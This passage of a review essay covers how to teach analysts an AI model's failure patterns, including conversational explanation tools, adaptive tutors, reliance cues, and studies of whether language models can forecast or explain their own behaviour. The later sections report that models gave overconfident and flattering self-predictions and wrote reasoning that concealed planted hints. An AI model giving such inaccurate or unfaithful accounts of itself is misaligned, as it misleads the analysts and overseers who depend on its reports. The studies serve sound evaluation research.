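The healthcare workers therefore got about 79% of all the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. The system failed to handle only six of more than 1,000 messages, so misreadings were probably less common here than in the language tests.

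These differences are large, but the researchers supplied the questions. One was whether glucose was more important than age for the prediction about a particular patient. A participant could type this almost word for word into TalkToModel, whereas with the dashboard she had to find the right page, choose the patient and compare the features. The study shows that conversation is a quick way to look up facts about a model, but not that people would think of useful questions themselves or know when to reject a prediction.

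Barbu and colleagues' comparison with a dashboard was much smaller. They kept results from only five of their ten participants after checking answer quality. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients.

The assistant also left one participant confused about which model made the predictions. When Barbu and colleagues asked participants to describe that model, this participant described the language model that ran the conversation. An analyst who made this mistake could trust a poor classifier because the language model wrote well.

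### Reading too much into an answer

Even a correct answer can mislead if its wording is too strong. One of TalkToModel's sample answers uses the template phrase "highly important" for body mass index, which has an average importance rank of 2.86 out of eight features. Few features mattered more, but body mass index could still have mattered little if the top feature accounted for nearly all of the prediction.

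People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't state. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Four saw that a feature had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that he should increase that feature. This doesn't follow, because feature importance describes the effect of the feature's current value, not the effect of changing it. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones.

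The researchers then showed the participants three kinds of explanation at once. Together these contained all the right answers, but they didn't reliably correct the participants' mistakes. Some participants took a second explanation as confirmation of what they had wrongly concluded from the first. A chat system that matched each question to the right explanation method didn't reliably help either, because its replies never identified what was wrong with the participants' original reasoning.

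Xuan and colleagues therefore built a system that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the system tells the user why, then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the system made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, for both kinds of explanation tested. The study tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether they knew where the model fails.

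The incident-report tutor could use the same method. When it told the analyst that the word "password" had strongly influenced the label, it could have added that this didn't show whether the label was right, and then offered the error rate on similar reports. She would have needed to ask three fewer questions.

### Menus or free text

A menu avoids misreadings, shows the analyst what she can ask, and lets the designers put the important questions in front of her. But a thorough menu becomes very long, as the 110 questions for the virtual doctor show, and it still can't include an objection that nobody foresaw.

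Free text lets an analyst use her own words and combine conditions, for example to ask about translated reports from one office in the past month. TalkToModel's commands cover 30 of 31 typical questions from a list based on interviews with designers of AI products. But an empty text box doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to ask, so Barbu and colleagues' assistant suggests follow-up questions.

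Researchers don't yet know whether free conversation is worth the extra complexity. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), a preliminary study, concludes that it is still unclear whether conversation improves performance, particularly where well-designed alternatives exist. The planned full study will compare conversation with structured questions and answers and with no help. More explanation can also lead people to rely too much on the AI, as happened in the loan-approval experiment by He and colleagues with both a dashboard and a chat.

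For a course on a model's failures, combining preset questions with free text seems safest. The question "How often is the model wrong on cases like this?" should always be on the screen, and analysts should be able to type follow-ups and objections. The system should also state how it has understood a typed question before answering, so that the analyst can correct any misunderstanding.

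## How the system adapts to what the learner knows

Two analysts may ask a tutor the same question about an AI model and need different answers. One already knows that the model performs poorly on machine-translated incident reports and wants to know how poorly, while the other has never noticed that some reports are translations. To tell them apart, an adaptive tutor repeatedly asks the learner to judge a case, updates its learner model from her answer, and uses the new estimate to choose the next question, example or explanation. KITT's scaffolding depends on such a loop, but its designers never specified one.

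### What one answer reveals

The standard simple way to update a learner model is Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that the learner either knows a skill or doesn't, and keeps an estimate of the probability that she does. Here the skill is recognising that the model is unreliable on translated reports. The tutor shows her a report with the model's label, and she accepts or overrides it. The method needs four numbers (these values are invented):

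- **P = 0.40:** the probability that she already knows the pattern
- **s = 0.10 (slip):** the probability that she answers wrongly although she knows it
- **g = 0.50 (guess):** the probability that she answers correctly without knowing it, since there are only two choices
- **t = 0.20 (learning rate):** the probability that she learns it from this round of practice if she didn't know it before

After each answer, the tutor applies one of the first two formulas and then the third:

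P(knows, given a correct answer) = P(1 − s) ÷ [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

P(knows, given a wrong answer) = Ps ÷ [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

New P = P(knows, given her answer) + [1 − P(knows, given her answer)] × t

For example, in a group of 100 analysts, 40 know the pattern, and 36 of them answer correctly. The other 60 don't, and 30 of them guess correctly. So analysts who know the pattern give 36 of the 66 correct answers, or 55%, but only 4 of the 34 wrong answers, or 12%.

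| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After the answer | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| After the learning step | 0.64 | 0.29 |

A correct answer is weak evidence of what an analyst knows. Four in a row would raise the estimate to 0.96, which looks like mastery, but an analyst who only guesses has a one in 16 chance of doing the same. Part of the rise comes from the assumed learning rate, without which the estimate would be 0.88. This assumption can also hide failure, because it keeps the estimate at 0.25 or above even for an analyst who gets every answer wrong.

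The tutor gets much more information from an answer if it also asks for a reason. Suppose the analyst has to point out what in the report made her doubt the label, and that this cuts the chance of a lucky answer to 10%. One correct answer then raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.86 before the learning step, about as much as nearly four plain answers would. Her reason also shows what she believes. If she overrode the label because the report was long, she was right by luck and has a misconception that the tutor can correct. But reasons take longer to give and are harder to mark.

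Accept-or-override choices have two further problems in a course on a model's limitations. The model in the example is right on a third of translated reports, so an analyst who applies the lesson and overrides the label will sometimes be marked wrong. Scoring whether she chose to check the report would be fairer. Also, an analyst who distrusts everything would get a perfect score if the tutor tested her only on the model's mistakes. The tutor has to mix in ordinary reports to find out whether she has learned the pattern or just become suspicious.

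### Related skills and forgetting

Basic knowledge tracing estimates each skill separately and assumes that people never forget. *PACE* (Chen, Zhang and Ma, 2026) describes a system for training emergency call-takers in Nashville that drops both assumptions. Its map of the job has 1,053 connected items, including skills such as asking whether a patient is conscious.

PACE keeps a tally of evidence for and against each skill. A language model reads the transcript of a practice call and sorts errors into slips, misconceptions and omissions. If a trainee has two points for a skill and three against, her estimated skill is 2/5, or 0.40. A slip adds half a point against her and lowers the estimate to 0.36, while a misconception adds one and a half points and lowers it to 0.31. A success that the caller prompted adds only half a point in her favor, because the trainee might not have managed it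 alone. A tutor for analysts could copy these rules, provided that it asked the analysts for reasons.

The system also estimates how fast each trainee learns and forgets. To account for forgetting, it multiplies her mastery of a skill by a factor that falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With one plausible set of values, a trainee would keep 81% of her mastery after a week without practice and 62% after four weeks. PACE then picks five practice calls at a time from 297 candidates to maximize the gain in estimated mastery.

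PACE's method for inferring one skill from another is less convincing. When PACE observes a skill, it multiplies the trainee's mastery of that skill by its similarity to a related one, then averages the result with the current estimate for the related skill. If both estimates are 0.90 and the similarity is 0.7, the estimate for the related skill falls to 0.77, even though the trainee has just done well. Inferring one skill from another is also risky in itself in a course on a model's failures, because learners already tend to stretch rules to cases they don't fit, as Stringham and colleagues found. An analyst who correctly distrusts translations from Portuguese may wrongly distrust those from German, and a tutor that inferred her knowledge had carried over wouldn't test her on German.

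In simulations, trainees taught by PACE reached competence 19.5% faster than with other leading methods and ended with 10.95% higher mastery. These trainees were language models playing a role, and the researchers set their learning and forgetting rates. On real cases, training officers agreed with 95.45% of PACE's choices. This suggests that PACE chooses practice calls much as a good trainer would, which is useful where trainers are scarce, but it doesn't show that human trainees learn more.

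### Choosing the next explanation

When an analyst hasn't understood something, the system still has to choose how to explain it again. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a system that makes this choice while explaining the board game Quarto. The listener can click a smiley to show whether she has understood, or type a question.

The system estimates how well she understands each fact about the game, and also tracks four things about her:

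- **Expertise:** what she knew about games beforehand. Positive feedback raises the estimate.
- **Cognitive load:** how much of her working memory the explanation takes up. The system infers this partly from whether she types more slowly and deletes more than usual, and assumes that experts have a lower load.
- **Attentiveness:** how likely she is to take in what she is told. The system infers this from how often she gives any feedback.
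- **Cooperativeness:** how willing she is to speak up when she doesn't understand. Typed questions and comments raise the estimate.

Each can be low, medium or high. A dynamic Bayesian network updates the probabilities after every response. It extends the reasoning behind knowledge tracing to several linked quantities.

The system can then introduce a new fact, explain an earlier one in more depth or answer a question, and it has several ways to do each. The table shows the main choices.

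| Aim | Way of explaining | Listener it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a fact | Plain statement | Beginner |
| Introduce a fact | Comparison with another game | Expert |
| Deepen a fact | Repeat it in other words | Beginner, even if inattentive |
| Deepen a fact | Give an example | Attentive beginner |
| Deepen a fact | Add further information | Expert, even if inattentive |
| Deepen a fact | Comparison with another game | Attentive expert |

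The system predicts how much each option would raise the listener's understanding. For the simplest kind of fact, if her expertise is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas predict an understanding of 0.70 after a plain statement and 0.82 after a comparison. If her expertise is 0.3, they predict 0.58 and 0.55, so the plain statement is slightly better. The system also estimates whether she will take in the explanation at all. If her attentiveness is 0.6, she has a 60% chance of taking in an example and an 80% chance of taking in a repetition.

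The learner's cognitive load limits how much she is told at once. At a load of 0.6, the system can present two simple facts or one harder fact.

Each choice of what to say also affects what the system can usefully say later. Robrecht and colleagues therefore treat the explanation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each one changes the situation for the next. Introducing a fact scores higher if the listener already understands the facts it depends on, and deepening a fact scores higher if that fact is close to what the system has just explained. The system simulates many possible continuations, picks the most promising next step, and repeats the process with updated estimates when the listener responds. It plans one block of related facts at a time to keep this fast enough for conversation.

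Robrecht and colleagues tested the system on five simulated listeners, with 140 conversations each. "Hermione" responded 90% of the time, and her feedback was mostly positive. "Neville" also responded often, but mostly to show he hadn't understood. The system needed about 135 steps on average to explain the game to Hermione and 482 for Neville. It mainly gave Hermione new facts, while it spent more of Neville's time deepening old ones. Oddly, the system used more comparisons than plain statements even for Neville, although his estimated expertise averaged 0.47 and the formula favours plain statements below 0.5.

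The fifth listener, "Luna", changed her behaviour every 30 steps. The system quickly lowered its estimate of her expertise when she was attentive and began to struggle. It raised the estimate slowly when she was inattentive and began to do well, because she then gave little feedback.

None of these listeners could learn anything. Hermione's expertise was only a high probability of giving positive feedback, so the test shows that the system responds to feedback but can't show that its explanations help anyone. Robrecht and colleagues call this a severe limitation. Real users may be more like the inattentive Luna, since the paper also reports that in an earlier study with people, typed questions and comments made up at most about 10% of what users could have contributed, compared with 40% for Hermione and Neville.

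SNAPE-PM never checks whether the listener has understood, which is the larger problem for a course on a model's failures. It raises its estimate of her understanding when it explains a fact and again when she clicks a smiley. An analyst could go through the whole list of failure patterns this way without judging any reports. SNAPE-PM's way of choosing explanations could still be useful, but the estimates should come from questions that she can get wrong.

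### Tracking reliance instead of knowledge

Some systems ignore what a person knows and watch only whether she relies on the machine. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, express over-trust and under-trust as pairs of inequalities:

Over-trust: her trust in the machine > her confidence in herself, but her real accuracy > the machine's

Under-trust: her trust in the machine < her confidence in herself, but her real accuracy < the machine's

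An analyst who uses the model presumably expects it to do better than she would, so the system can infer her expectation from her choice without measuring her trust or confidence. To tell whether she is right, it also needs estimates of her accuracy and the model's. In the incident-report example, the model labels 33% of translated reports correctly and the analyst 78%, so she over-trusts the model if she accepts its labels on them. On other reports, the model gets 85% right and she gets 75%, so she under-trusts it if she labels them herself.

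Okamura and Yamada tested the over-trust rule with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or look at the photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable until a storm began and 50% reliable afterwards, and an on-screen gauge showed its reliability throughout. During the storm, most groups got a cue if they chose the automatic inspection and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

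| Cue | Share inspected by hand in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Cartoon drone | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 63% | 72% |

The group without cues had inspected 15% by hand before the storm, so the gauge and the thunder had little effect on them. Only the written message ("This choice might not be a good idea") led to significantly more manual inspection than no cue. It also made people significantly better at telling roads with potholes from those without. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The analysis covered 116 of the 194 participants because the others flew off course and ran out of time.

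It is unclear what the participants learned. With the written message, the share who triggered a cue fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth. They may have realised that the drone was unreliable in storms, or they may just have learned that pressing one of the buttons triggered a cue. If the weather had cleared, participants who had realised that storms were the problem would have gone back to the automatic inspection, while those who had only learned to avoid the button might not have. But the storm lasted until the end, and nobody tested the participants afterwards without cues.

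The rule also responds only after a person makes a bad choice. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes Pred-RC, a system meant to anticipate that choice. Participants typed out distorted characters or let an AI do it, and the system could show them the AI's confidence in its answer as a cue. Pred-RC uses a person's past choices and cues to predict how likely she is to use the AI on the next image, with and without the cue. It then compares both predictions with the AI's chance of success.

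For one image, Pred-RC predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would use the AI if shown the cue and a 34.9% chance if not. The AI's chance of success was 85.4%. Showing the cue would reduce the gap between the chance of use and the chance of success from 50.5 points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed it, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

Giving fewer cues matters because people can find them annoying or stop noticing them, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* adds that monitoring them constantly can increase workload. In a test with 52 people, people's choices matched the AI's successes about equally well whether Pred-RC gave many cues or few. When the cues came at random, people did worse as the number of cues fell. But the people with random cues came from an earlier round of data collection, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.

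Pred-RC's predictions about people can also be badly wrong. One participant saw the AI fail three times in a row and stopped using it. Two images later, Pred-RC still predicted a 96% chance that the participant would use the AI. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that Pred-RC gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which usually meant that the AI would do well.

The bigger weakness is that Pred-RC ignores how good people are at the task, as Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge. Participants who did the typing themselves were right 84.4% of the time, so for the image the AI had an 85.4% chance of getting right, it hardly mattered whether the participant or the AI did it. Matching a person's reliance to the AI's chance of success is also a strange target. If the AI is 85% likely to be right and the person would do worse, they should use it every time.

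Both systems could prevent mistakes at work, even if the analyst learned nothing. But a cue can't help her when it is missing or when she moves to software without it. A learner model tracks what she knows, so it can't detect when she knows the pattern but accepts the label anyway. It would make sense to track her knowledge during the course and her reliance on the AI afterwards, and to offer a refresher when her reliance doesn't match what she knows.

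### Claude teaching Claude Code

*Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a ten-module course that adapts to its learners, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, teaches software engineers to use Claude Code itself. The agent starts as a patient guide and explains less in later modules.

After each of Claude's replies, a script looks for keywords in the learner's last message and scores it from 1 to 5. "Why does" earns 5, while "just do it" earns 1. A very short reply to a long explanation also earns 1. After three low scores in a row, Claude offers more help at the start of the next session. At the end of a module, the learner moves up a level if her average is at least 3.8 and most of her messages were productive. She can also move down, and she is never told when her level changes.

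The script measures how a learner talks, which is a poor measure of what she knows. An engineer who replies "ok, got it" because she has understood gets a 1, while one who asks "why does" about something she has misunderstood gets a 5. Naboulsi concedes that the script may misclassify messages and that he chose the thresholds by judgment.

Twenty-seven engineers from one organisation rated their own abilities before and after the course. The average rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5, and all ten items improved significantly. Ratings rose most for hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points in Claude's work. Beginners gained 1.18 points and advanced users 0.46. Naboulsi had no control group and didn't test what the engineers could do, and they knew he had designed the course. He also didn't compare the adaptive version with a fixed one, so the gains aren't evidence that adapting the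 course helped.

Even a reliable rise in these ratings wouldn't show better calibration. The engineers rated their confidence in themselves, whereas calibration concerns their trust in the model. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* has a similar weakness, since it asked people to judge their own calibration and didn't measure the system's performance.

An engineer could rightly feel more confident about setting up a hook and still wrongly believe Claude whenever it reports that its code works. The survey item closest to this problem was about correcting Claude when it goes off track, and its average rating rose from 3.04 to 3.67. The increase could reflect real skill, but an engineer who never notices when Claude goes off track might also rate herself highly. A better test would have the engineers predict which of 20 tasks Claude would complete correctly,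 and then run the tasks.

### Adapting to the wrong thing

A tutor can also adapt in ways that help people do well during training but not keep the skill. Johnson (2025), in *Advancing Expertise Development Through Adaptive Human-AI Training*, combined 12 studies from fields such as aviation, medicine and defence, and found that adaptive training improved performance by 0.56 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.72 for novices, 0.45 for intermediate learners and 0.32 for advanced ones, though advanced learners may have had less room to improve.

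Johnson's main criticism is that most systems aim for quick gains in accuracy or speed. Few of the studies followed learners beyond the first sessions, and few of the systems recorded why a trainee made a decision. The systems could therefore miss a misunderstanding that hadn't yet caused an error.

A course on a model's failures could easily overestimate what an analyst has learned. Suppose the tutor highlights the translation software's note whenever she hesitates. She will get more reports right, and a simple learner model will rate the pattern as learned. But nothing is highlighted at work, so she may miss the note there. The tutor should give less credit for answers that followed a hint, as PACE does with prompted successes, and test her again weeks later without help.

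Another mistake is to give learners the explanations they like. Chen and colleagues warn that trainees may prefer practice calls they can complete easily, when they would learn more from calls at the edge of their ability. Explanations can have the same problem. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), Silva, Schrum and colleagues had people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city with advice from an AI that was wrong about 30% of the time. The AI explained its advice with a sentence, a coloured map of what mattered in the picture, or a decision tree. Participants had learned to spot signs of bad advice, such as an explanation that mentioned the weather.

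In a study with 30 people, explanations written as sentences were the most popular and led to the fewest mistakes. But individuals didn't always prefer the kind of explanation they used best. In a second study, an adaptive system that balanced preference against performance led to fewer mistakes than maximising preference or choosing explanations at random. A tutor can therefore let an analyst say which explanations she likes, but it should also check which ones help her catch the model's errors.

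### Does adaptive training work better than fixed training?

No study found so far compares adaptive with fixed training on a model's limitations. Silva and colleagues come close because their participants had to detect bad advice, but their system adapted the form of the explanations during the task and didn't teach them where the AI fails.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), the most closely related study of teaching, is about predicting what a robot will do. Its example is a delivery robot whose penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for taking a step. The robot first takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, so the learner knows that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is. She might expect the robot to take four extra steps as well, but the next demonstration shows that it would go through the mud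 instead.

The system tracks many hypotheses about which penalties the learner thinks determine the robot's behaviour, and gives more weight to those that fit the demonstrations she has seen and her test answers. If she fails a test, it corrects her, gives a demonstration aimed at the mistake and tests her again. In the user study, this method reduced the severity of learners' errors in predicting the robot's behaviour by 43% compared with a baseline. That is encouraging, but adaptation may account for only part of the improvement, because the method also includes the tests and corrections. The study also measured how well learners predicted what the robot would do, which is different from knowing when it will be wrong.

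A later paper, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), used the same kind of learner model to plan lessons but gave every participant the same ones, to stay consistent with earlier studies. It therefore did not isolate the effect of adaptation, though it mentions that the model could tailor demonstrations to each learner.

A good test of adaptation would give two groups the same failure patterns and the same amount of practice. In one group, the tutor would choose each case based on the learner's own answers. Each person in the other group would get the sequence chosen for someone in the first, so that only the fit to the learner differed. A few weeks later, both groups would judge new cases without the tutor, including many on which the model is right. A third group that repeats the lessons it got wrong, as in IntegrAI, would also be worth adding. With only five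 or ten failure patterns to teach, this repetition might work nearly as well as a full learner model, and it would be much easier to build.

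## Whether a model can report its own limits

A tutor that adapts well to an analyst will still mislead her if its facts about the model are wrong. When the model is a language model, the easiest way to get these facts is to ask it. The analyst can ask it to predict whether it will classify the next report correctly, describe the kinds of report it usually gets wrong, or explain why it chose "phishing". Researchers have tested each kind of answer separately.

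### Forecasts of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short programming tasks. Before attempting each task, the model estimated its probability of success. Every model was overconfident, with an average estimate higher than the share of tasks it solved. Most models still did better than chance at telling tasks they would pass from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models showed an improving trend.

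Overconfidence and poor discrimination are separate faults. Suppose two models each classify ten reports and get five right, and each forecasts its chance of being right on every report. The first model forecasts 90% for each report it gets right and 80% for each one it gets wrong, so it is overconfident even though its forecasts separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The second model forecasts 50% every time, which matches its accuracy but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

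The first model's forecasts average 85%, so it is overconfident by 35 points, but it discriminates perfectly between its correct reports and its errors. An analyst who rechecks every report with a forecast below 90% will find all five errors. The second model isn't overconfident, but its forecasts don't help her choose which reports to check. Barkan and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a task the model solved had a higher forecast than a task it failed, with ties counted as half. The first model scores 1 and the second scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But the analyst could only know to use 90% as the cutoff if someone had compared the first model's forecasts with its results.

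In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models remained overconfident. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, but its discrimination had not improved.

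The contracts came from tasks that either every model had solved or every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore do well using only general information about which tasks are hard for language models, with no information about its own abilities.

In a third experiment, ten models made a new forecast after every step of a long software repair. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

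The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found the same overconfidence in three newer models. One, GLM-5.2, is large, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The models had to complete computer tasks from TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 by typing commands, and the researchers measured their true success rates over 32 attempts per task.

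| Model | Overconfidence on TBLite | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Squared error on TBLite | Squared error of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The last column, calculated from the published success rates, gives the score for always forecasting the model's average success rate, whatever the task. Lower scores are better, so this constant forecast would beat all three models' own forecasts. Much of the models' error is overconfidence, which is easy to correct. But subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its forecasts would only bring the scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, close to those of the constant forecast.

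On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Asking a small model after an attempt whether it succeeded may not help either. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, but only one was.

The two identical forecasts suggest that a model may be estimating how hard a task looks rather than how well it will do. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models and six benchmarks. When one model predicted it would answer a question correctly and another didn't, the confident model was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed on which were difficult and differed in how readily they predicted success.

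Training can make a model's confidence a much better forecast of its accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after it. The comparison is imperfect, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from internal activity. The training also needs many questions with known answers, so a builder still has to test the model.

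### General descriptions of weaknesses

*EvalTree* (2025) judges a written list of weaknesses by two standards similar to the error ratio and coverage of a failure pattern. A model's list of its own weaknesses could do poorly on either.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models from six companies to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning. Some evaluations measured accuracy or tool misuse, and one measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how well each source predicted which situations would produce more of the behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

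| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Accuracy by subject only |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about AI in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
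| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general. In the last column, which matters most for a course on failure patterns, the best guide to a model's weak subjects was the measured accuracy of other models. This result isn't enough for a builder to test one model and teach the results for all of them, because the figures show whether models do badly on the same subjects, not how often each one fails. Whole subjects are also much broader than a pattern like machine-translated reports.

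Models also gave flattering answers when asked about themselves. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for AI in general. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject.

Blandfort and Pawar also showed each model a record of its past behaviour. This raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, an outsider, reached 0.28 from the same records. The useful information was therefore in the records, and the models had no advantage in interpreting their own.

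Models also misjudge the limits of their knowledge. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models could write questions that a model couldn't answer, and nearly all of them wrote factual questions that they clearly could answer.

A model's description of itself can still suggest things to test. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found in preliminary studies that such descriptions provided useful hypotheses, although the benefits were small and depended on the setting. If a model reports that it struggles with translation, a builder can test it on 50 translations.

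### Reasons for an output

An analyst who asks why the model chose "phishing" will get a fluent answer, but it may not describe what produced the label. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. Models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning. Similarly, participants in experiments by Nisbett and Wilson confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones.

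Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether someone earned more than $50,000. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar person, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects, minus any errors it adds:

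Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, for example, the gain is 7.5 of a possible 25 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information.

The explanations were also sometimes badly misleading. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

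To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop appeared in all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But an unrelated model could supply most of what made the explanations useful.

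The predictions also came from other models, so the study doesn't show that people would benefit as much. An analyst who can predict that the model will label the next report "phishing" still has to work out whether the label is correct.

Asking a model what would have changed its answer has similar problems. In an earlier example, the tutor found out by changing words and running the model again. If the model makes up a change without running this test, the change may be so large that it explains nothing, such as rewriting the whole report, or too small to change the label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found this trade-off and concluded that such explanations are at best ineffective and at worst misleading.

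*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often proposed input changes that altered their own decisions. One way of prompting made the proposed changes smaller and more like human reasoning, but less likely to alter the decision. A tutor can avoid showing analysts changes that fail by running the model on each one first.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether models can observe their own internal states. Researchers altered a Claude model's internal activity to represent a concept, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Models sometimes reported the injected concept accurately, but not consistently.

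*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a topic. Two models that had passed the original test often wrongly reported this as an injected thought. When given a separate answer option for manipulated prompts, Llama-3.1-70B performed at about chance, so the models may have detected only that something was odd.

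Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models judged how strongly their internal activity favoured a fact they knew, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama-3-70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, so the model could have achieved its score without examining its internal activity.

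Singh and colleagues don't rule out introspection in models. They mention research in which models learned to give random weights to different features and then reported those weights accurately. But detecting an injected thought is very different from detecting a tendency to mislabel translated reports.

### An account built from the model's record

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) took the information from the model's mistakes instead. Their model was a random forest, which predicts by combining the votes of many decision trees. It used California census data to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000, and was right on 80% of new cases.

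They built the account of its mistakes in four steps:

1. They ran the model on people whose incomes they knew.
2. They replaced each person's income label with a note of whether the model had been right or wrong.
3. They balanced the data so that it held equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.
4. They trained a single decision tree to tell the two apart from details such as age, education and working hours.

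Each branch of the tree ends in a group of similar people, and the researchers calculated the model's accuracy for each group. A new person falls into one of the groups, so the tree can give an accuracy figure for her too.

The tree was only 66% accurate on the balanced data, where guessing would give 50%. If it does equally well on right and wrong predictions, then among 100 ordinary cases it would flag about 13 of the 20 errors and 27 of the 80 correct predictions, so only about a third of its warnings would be justified. The tree might have done better with different data, because the researchers trained it on the same cases the model had learned from. The model was 90% accurate on those cases, so they may be a poor guide to its mistakes on new people.

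The tree had 517 nodes, which makes about 259 groups. Behzad and colleagues decided the tree would overwhelm people, so they showed them only a figure, such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". The participants therefore never learned which people the model tends to misjudge, or why.

The study had 272 participants in five groups. Each participant judged ten practice cases and 40 test cases, and learned after each case whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight of the test cases.

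| What participants saw besides the person's details | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, but this comparison is weak because the researchers recruited the people without the AI separately instead of assigning them at random. Seeing the AI's accuracy for similar people raised scores by only 2.5 points, or one case in 40, compared with seeing its prediction alone.

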